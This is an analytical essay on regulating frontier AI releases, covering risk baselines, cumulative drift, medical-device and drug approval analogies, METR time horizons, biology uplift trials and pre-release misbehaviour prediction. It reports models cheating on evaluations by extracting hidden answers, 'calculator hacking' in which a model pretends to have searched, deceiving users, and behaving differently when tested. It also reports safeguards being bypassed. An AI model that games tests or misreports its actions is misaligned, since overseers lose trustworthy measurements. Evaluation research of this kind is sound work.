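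This change of mind is reasonable if the foreign model has open weights, but much less so if the model runs on a company's servers and its developer or government could still restrict it. Changing one's mind in that second case could let two developers each justify a release by pointing to the other's.

A regulator could use both approaches by setting a fixed ceiling on total risk and, below it, using marginal risk to decide which models need the most attention. If total risk exceeded the ceiling, refusing one more model would not be enough, and the regulator would also have to act on models already in use. The Forum mentions a weaker compromise, in which each developer commits to safeguards at least as strict as those now common in the industry and shares enough information for others to do the same. That would prevent a developer from falling behind its peers, but it would not make developers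 improve their safeguards, or help if they all relaxed them together.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a rule allows each release to increase risk by up to 15% over the one before, and each release increases it by 10%. Every release passes, but after *n* releases the risk is 1.1^*n* times its starting level. It more than doubles by the eighth release and reaches about 2.6 times its starting level by the tenth. A developer that releases a model every two months would double the risk in 16 months without breaking the rule. If each release used the full 15%, ten releases would quadruple the risk (1.15^10 ≈ 4).

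If reviewers instead compare each model with the original, the first release still passes the 15% rule, but the second fails because it is 21% above the original. If they keep the previous model as the baseline, they would have to tighten the allowance to 1.4% per release to hold ten releases within 15% overall. No existing test of dangerous ability can measure a difference that small.

Even a 10% increase is hard to measure. Suppose that the original model succeeds at some dangerous task in 20% of attempts and its successor in 22%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly

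7.8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

attempts with each model, which comes to about 6,500. By the tenth release the success rate is about 52%, and some 30 attempts with each model are enough to distinguish it from the original. A reviewer who always compares a model with its predecessor could therefore find no significant difference ten times in a row, while a cheap test against the original would have shown that the risk had more than doubled.

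That test requires someone to have kept the original working. When METR (2026) revised its main test in January, it re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed significant changes to the testing software.

Drift can be acceptable. People may decide that ten generations of better models are worth 2.6 times the risk, or better defences may have offset some of the increase. But comparing each model only with the last means that nobody has to decide whether the total increase is acceptable.

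### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

American law has allowed this kind of step-by-step comparison for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (the predicate). The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. The oldest predicates were on sale before the law took effect, so some chains of comparison begin with devices the FDA had never reviewed.

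The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the process in 2011 at the FDA's request. It concluded that equivalence to a device that was never assessed is not evidence of safety and recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one chain of comparisons back to its beginning. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in 2008 without requiring a clinical trial. The implant's ancestry included 95 devices and covered more than five decades. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from a British registry showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Each manufacturer in the chain had only to show that its device was enough like an earlier one, so nobody had to claim that the ASR XL was much like a hip from the 1960s.

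Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in a larger group of devices, those that had received the FDA's most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the devices whose predicates they could identify, 44% had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices cleared on the basis of recalled predicates were about six times as likely to be recalled themselves. The comparisons may not have caused the failures, because some kinds of device are riskier than others and their predicates are usually of the same kind. But a recall should make reviewers re-examine every device that descends from the recalled one, and the law does not generally stop manufacturers from citing a predicate that its maker withdrew voluntarily.

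The process also has advantages. Most cleared devices never have a serious recall, and a full trial for every new screw or catheter would delay improvements, including repairs to known faults. A full evaluation would cause similar delays for an AI model whose developer has only fixed a bug or strengthened a refusal. But a chain of AI models would grow much faster than a chain of hip implants, and each new model can have abilities its predecessor lacked.

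### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, also lets them use a comparison, but with stricter conditions. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. It has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

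The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment and been covered in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know this about their own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

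The new model must also meet its own conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

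If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to arrange an independent evaluation of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model to assess that risk afterwards. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model.

These conditions prevent most of the drift described above. A model with a 10% higher score would not qualify, and even if developers treated a 1% increase as negligible each time, ten releases would add only about 10%. The most capable new models will rarely qualify for the same reason, so the conditions mainly benefit smaller variants and minor updates. Allowing comparison with models from before July 2025 is a weaker point because, like the devices from before 1976, these models are accepted based on their release date instead of a full assessment, although a developer with reason to doubt one cannot use it for comparison.

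The Code uses a different baseline for protecting models against theft. It exempts a developer from that commitment if the developer's model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But a single open release can therefore remove the duty to protect every weaker model.

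### Why a capability has no single value

American device law and the European Code both depend on judging whether two products are equivalent. This is difficult for AI models because the same model can get very different scores depending on how people test it.

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, and models are often several times faster than people. METR estimates it in these steps:

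1. It pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve, *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

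The length of the horizon depends on the success rate chosen, here 50%. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

METR's human baseline comes from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have never seen the project before, so METR likens their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer and thinks an employee who knew the code would be faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. These are reasonable objections to using the graph to forecast the job market. For screening, the larger problem is that a regulator worries about novice attackers, who would take far longer than these professionals or never finish.

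The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones that distinguish the newest models from each other. The January 2026 version of METR's test had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) acknowledges that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than 25%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend that forecasters use is therefore much more certain than the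 level of the horizons, which is what matters for a capability threshold.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

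Changing the tasks can change a comparison even when the models stay the same. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This raised the ratio between them from 16 to 59. Under a rule that allowed at most a 50-fold increase over GPT-4, GPT-5 would have passed before the revision and failed after it.

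METR also needs some tasks that a model fails, or it cannot put an upper limit on the model's ability. Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that these include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

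### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

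| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Compared with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, Sol could be about equal, six times as capable, or more than 20 times as capable.

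The best way to treat cheating depends on the harm being assessed. If the worry is that a model could do months of research alone, copying a hidden answer shows very little, because real research has no hidden answer to copy. For hacking, finding an unintended way into a system is much closer to the dangerous skill, and counting it as a failure would make the model look safer than it is. When the direct measurement failed, METR relied partly on a comparison with other models. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and therefore not able to automate AI research fully.

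### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every developer's model, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work.

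The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

ARC Prize says that the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the developer's shows what a model can do with the features made for it. Many people mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness. That makes Astra's score look 13 times as high, but it is eight times as high when both models use the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved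 Sol's results too. If those settings tripled Sol's 7.8%, Astra's 99.9% would be only about four times as high.

Human baselines also differ, so a claim that a model has "passed the human baseline" could refer to ordinary people playing a game or to professional engineers writing software. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and, for each game level, used the median number of actions among those who completed it as the baseline. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

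OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This would avoid harnesses altogether, and developers could do it before they turn a model into a product. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the idea but notes that the scores depend on how each developer splits text into tokens and leave out everything a model learns after its initial training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, but METR's time horizons for them were about four minutes and six hours, respectively.

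### What a usable baseline would have to specify

A rule that a new system must be "no more dangerous than existing models" is usable only if it specifies the exact version of the reference system, the date, and the safeguards in force. A model that refuses most harmful requests is a different reference from the same model without its safeguards. The rule would also need to describe the user, such as a beginner with a month and $1,000 or a team of professionals, because a model can be harmless with one and dangerous with the other.

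Each comparison should state which skill it covers, because a system can be much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Two models could have the same average while one was much better at the skill that matters for an attack, so reviewers should compare dangerous skills one by one.

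The rule would also have to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and how cheating is treated. Attackers will choose whatever settings work best, so a test of danger should give every model, including the reference model, its strongest available setup. Reviewers cannot rely on published research for the reference score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the evaluation took place. A regulator that used such scores would underestimate what people can already do and so overestimate what a new model adds.

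A comparison rule also needs a limit on the permitted increase and a way to handle uncertain measurements. If the limit were a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol would pass on METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours, but the uncertainty interval around that estimate reaches 40 hours. A cautious rule would compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, which would also give the developer a reason to pay for better measurement. The limit should apply both to the increase since the last release and to the total increase since a fixed reference system that has had a full assessment.

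Someone must maintain that reference model and its test tasks, and the tasks will eventually become too easy and need replacing. The rule should specify who may replace them and when. The regulator should publish results on both the old and new tasks, as METR did in January, so people can see how much of a change in scores comes from the models and how much from the test.

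## What tests leave uncertain

In a fuller assessment of a frontier system, testers usually give the model problems that require dangerous knowledge or skill and try to get past its safeguards. Researchers may also run trials in which people attempt a harmful task, or a harmless substitute, with the model's help. Outside evaluators then repeat or extend some of this work.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in the same month that, even with extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Krueger is right that no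 finite set of tests proves safety, but tests can establish limits on how dangerous a system is, and these are sometimes tight enough to act on.

### What each kind of test can establish

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains the limits of each test the company ran on Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. One test asked 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam got 61% right, while a score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. This is good evidence that Beam knows the material, but it does not establish that Beam could guide a beginner through the work or that the beginner's experiment would succeed.

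A low score on such a test would have been more informative than a high one, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to teach a user much. Developers used to rely on low scores to rule out danger, but all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert score, so developers can no longer use the test to rule out danger from any of them.

Other tests give the model tools and a longer task. In one, Beam had to divide ten DNA sequences into fragments that a laboratory could order and rejoin, and it succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. Software checked the designs, so it is unclear whether a supplier would have accepted the orders or whether the fragments would have joined in a real laboratory. Reflection excluded two attempts that ran out of time after repeated errors. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 82% to 77%.

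Tests of safeguards measure which requests a model will carry out. Beam correctly refused about 65% of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-best result of the 13 models. Each request is a single message, so the test shows how Beam responds to someone who asks plainly and gives up after a refusal. To imitate a more persistent user, developers hire experts to rephrase requests or spread them over a long conversation. These experts can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but they may miss others in the time they have. A person can also download the weights of a model like Beam and retrain it to stop refusing.

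Getting past safeguards may not take much expertise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices access to several commercial models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

### The arithmetic of clean results

If a system completes a thousand independent trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule from the first section puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures.

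| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

As the last row shows, testers who want to limit the expected number of failures to one need three times as many clean trials as there will be uses. A developer might manage that with short automated prompts, but could not with expert attackers or with agents that work on each task for hours.

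The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. Many failures would also do no harm, because the answer is wrong or the person asking is just curious. A single failure in 1,000 trials makes little difference to the upper bound, raising it from 0.3% to about 0.47%. What the model did when it failed usually matters more than that increase.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often are not. Suppose that testers write 20 attacks and try 50 wordings of each. If the model handles all the wordings of an attack in the same way, the testers have in effect run 20 trials instead of 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the graders, which are often other AI models, notice every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the upper bound doubles.

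The assumption that real use resembles the trials causes the most trouble. Suppose that after the release somebody publishes a prompt that defeats the safeguards half the time, and that one in every hundred uses involves that prompt. The failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in ten million uses, which is above the upper bound from 1,000 clean trials. The testers calculated that bound correctly, but they sampled from the requests they could think of, and this prompt did not exist yet. Ordinary users also change their habits when a new model can do things the old one could not.

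### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials with human users measure uplift most directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus the participants produced was harmless. The organisers gave them no protocols and did not tell them which materials to choose.

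The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

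This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI gave no uplift. Only nine people finished, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had chosen the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that with so few finishers, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

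Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of them.

The researchers also used a statistical model to combine the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced that chance by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution.

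These figures are not enough for a regulator who has to prove that the models were dangerous, or for a developer who has to prove that they gave no uplift. The trial does make a fivefold or tenfold increase in success unlikely, at least for these models and similar novices.

A determined attacker might get more out of the same models than the trial's participants did. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In other ways the trial was easier than an attack, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish.

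### Trials that test plans and knowledge

The trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues took place entirely on computers and found much more uplift. Participants answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices probably weren't getting all the help they could.

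The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from these two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is the natural reading, since both trials used models from mid-2025. But the ratios of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because one trial counted successful experiments and the other counted correct answers.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, reported a larger trial from Amazon in July 2026 with a newer, unreleased model. The 527 participants, who had no expert knowledge, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some never used it, and others used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the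 model had contributed to.

The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all three conditions. The developer then added training against the problem and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the test was repeated.

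These conditions protect well against false alarms, but they make real effects easier to miss. A model that greatly helped people write new plans, but did not help them improve existing ones, would pass. This could realistically happen, because the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one of the four fields. The finding of no material uplift in biology therefore depends partly on how much evidence the researchers chose to require.

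Reflection's trial of Beam, published in November 2026, shows how little a small sample can establish. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that is also free to download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

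Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no internet-only group for comparison. The sample is also too small to exclude a serious problem. None of the ten Beam users came near a score of 56, but the exact 95% upper bound on the proportion of novices who would is 26%, or about one in four. The trial does offer weak evidence for the narrower claim that Beam adds no risk beyond Kimi, and Reflection used the trial as one part of a wider assessment of marginal risk. Since nobody can withdraw Beam, it would have been worth waiting for stronger evidence.

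None of these later trials took place in a laboratory, and no published follow-up to the trial by Hong and colleagues appears to use models from 2026. Reflection reports it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Predicting misbehaviour from old conversations

A model can also cause harm without anyone trying to misuse it, for example by deceiving a user about what it has done. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to predict how often this will happen. Researchers at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated system searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted the known kinds. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on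 real conversations with the model to check the predictions.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For the earlier models, they made the comparison in retrospect.

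The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with an older approach that reuses prompts on which previous models misbehaved. When a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and the older approach 54%, close to chance. When the researchers also included misbehaviour such as deception, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

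Its predictions of the rates themselves were less reliable. Most were within a factor of two to five, but the worst, for "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the graders found 35.2. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation software and the live product, which they expect to be able to fix.

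Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall error was no lower. This is a limited weakness, because many rates hardly changed, and a forecast of no change can never warn of a new problem. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better on eight.

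The method's main limitation for screening is that it covers only ordinary conversations. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the model directly. It generates only one reply, so it cannot test how the model responds to a user who persists. The old conversations also contain few attempts at anything the old model could not do. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

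Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and outside services. Running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate those systems' responses in coding tasks from its own staff. When the imitating model had enough background information, an AI judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. This is promising, but it does not guarantee that the tested model would behave the same way in both.

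Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Using realistic conversations in tests reduces this problem.

### What outside evaluators cannot see

The simulation works best with recent private conversations, which only the developer has. To see how well an outsider could predict misbehavior rates, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time.

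Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which may reveal that it misled the user on purpose. When the graders could not see that reasoning, the average error for misbehaviour such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although chance could explain the difference. So an outside evaluator could still learn something useful from public data. But the study tested only OpenAI's models, on conversations between people and earlier OpenAI models, so outsiders may do worse with another company's models.

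Other restrictions affect tests of dangerous ability more than tests of everyday behaviour. An evaluator who receives a model with its safeguards on may not be able to tell whether it lacks a skill or is refusing to show it. An evaluator who cannot retrain the model will not learn what an attacker could do with a stolen or downloaded copy. An evaluator with a week's access has no time for the kind of trial that Hong and colleagues ran. A report that outside experts found nothing alarming therefore means little unless it states which version they tested, for how long and with what access.

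### What more testing would settle

More research would reduce some of this uncertainty. The laboratory trial, for example, was too small. Given the success rate in the internet group, researchers would need roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Further trials could also train participants to use AI better or recruit people with more experience.

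A shortage of people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. One of the trial's researchers described this shortage in an article for METR (2026) and put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, much of it fixed. Four people had worked on the trial for more than a year.

Good evidence can change expert opinion. Before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from reading each other's forecasts, though, and forecasters can agree and still be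 wrong.

Some uncertainty would remain after any amount of testing before release. Researchers cannot let anyone carry out an attack to see whether a plan works, so experts have to guess, and Gupta and colleagues call this an "irreducible property" of such research. Testers also cannot try prompts that attackers have not yet invented, or tools that others have not yet built around the model. They cannot deliberately test for harms that nobody has thought of, although a broad search may find some by luck.

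Much of the uncertainty falls between these cases, because testing could reduce it but would take too long. METR's article notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The article proposes using quicker tests for each release and running large trials about twice a year to check how well those tests predict real uplift. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. The article acknowledges that this does not work for an irreversible release, or when the possible harm in the meantime is too great.

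Reviewers who want more evidence should therefore ask for tests that address their particular doubt. A second thousand clean trials would lower the upper bound from 0.3% to 0.15%, but repeating the same kinds of prompt would do little to settle whether attackers will find a method the testers have not thought of. However valuable waiting may be, reviewers should be able to name a result that would lead them to clear the system and that the developer could realistically produce before they postpone a decision, because more testing would otherwise only delay it.

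## Who must prove safety or danger in other approval regimes

Regulators of chemicals, aircraft, drugs and building projects also have to decide before all the evidence is in. The laws they work under mostly settle in advance what happens when a question remains unanswered. The most lenient rules let the product or project go ahead, while the strictest require the regulator to refuse it. American chemicals law has moved some way from the lenient approach towards the strict one.

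### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. For the law's first 40 years, the company could go ahead when the review period ended unless the EPA stepped in. The EPA could order tests of a new chemical only after showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment would be exposed to a lot of it. EDF, an environmental campaign group, calls this a "Catch-22" because showing a possible risk is hard without data. A company that had never tested its chemical was therefore better placed than one that had tested it and found a problem.

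Congress changed this in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*, the EPA now has to reach one of three findings before manufacture can begin:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must then act to protect against that risk, with a ban if necessary.
- The information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or exposure to it will be substantial. The EPA must then issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.
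- The chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The company can then start at once.

When the EPA judges whether a risk is unreasonable, it must ignore costs and all factors other than risk. It must also consider groups of people who are especially exposed or susceptible.

Under the second finding, a lack of information is enough to justify restrictions, but these can fall well short of a ban. The company may make the chemical under the EPA's order while it develops the missing information. For example, the EPA might cap the quantity or forbid release into rivers until the company has tested the chemical on fish. An AI regulator with the same power could allow a model's release to vetted laboratories while a larger uplift trial was running.

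If the EPA misses its deadline, which it can extend by up to 90 days, it normally has to refund the company's fee. It still has to make a finding, and the company has to wait for it. A slow review therefore delays a product, whereas under the old law it would have let the product through.

The company and the EPA share the burden of proof. The company must submit what it knows or can reasonably find out, but this section of the law doesn't generally require it to run new tests before applying. The EPA must then reach a decision, and the "not likely" standard allows some doubt to remain.

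### Aircraft

The manufacturer of a new airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of the design. Federal regulations require the manufacturer to show that the design meets every applicable airworthiness requirement. According to *Certified Safe*, the company consults the FAA at the design stage, and together they plan tests on prototypes. Engineers load the structure and expose it to extreme conditions on the ground, and they run other tests in flight. The FAA issues the certificate once it has verified that the tests demonstrate compliance. If the evidence on any requirement is inconclusive, the company must produce better evidence.

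This system is demanding, but it mostly covers dangers that someone has already written into a requirement. The FAA can write special conditions for a novel design feature, and it must be satisfied that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing the problem. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of a design from the 1960s. Its new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and did not fully understand what the software could do. Two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

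*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes. It also ends before the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, though the airliner's design did not cause that one.

### Drugs

The rules for drugs deal with missing evidence more directly. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the FDA must refuse a new drug if any one of several grounds applies. Four of them concern the evidence that the drug is safe and works:

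- The company's studies do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe.
- The results show that the drug is unsafe, or "do not show that such drug is safe".
- The FDA has "insufficient information to determine" whether the drug is safe.
- There is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the company claims.

The FDA therefore refuses a drug if the company's tests are missing, badly chosen or inconclusive, even without evidence of harm. But if none of the listed grounds for refusal applies, the FDA must approve the drug, so an official with a vague unease about it has to connect that unease to one of those grounds.

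The statute defines "substantial evidence" of effectiveness as adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. One good trial with other confirming evidence can be enough. Safety has no such definition and no numerical limit. In practice, whether a drug counts as safe depends on its benefit, so doctors can give cancer patients drugs that would be unacceptable for treating headaches. The EPA, by contrast, cannot excuse a chemical's risk on the grounds that the chemical is useful.

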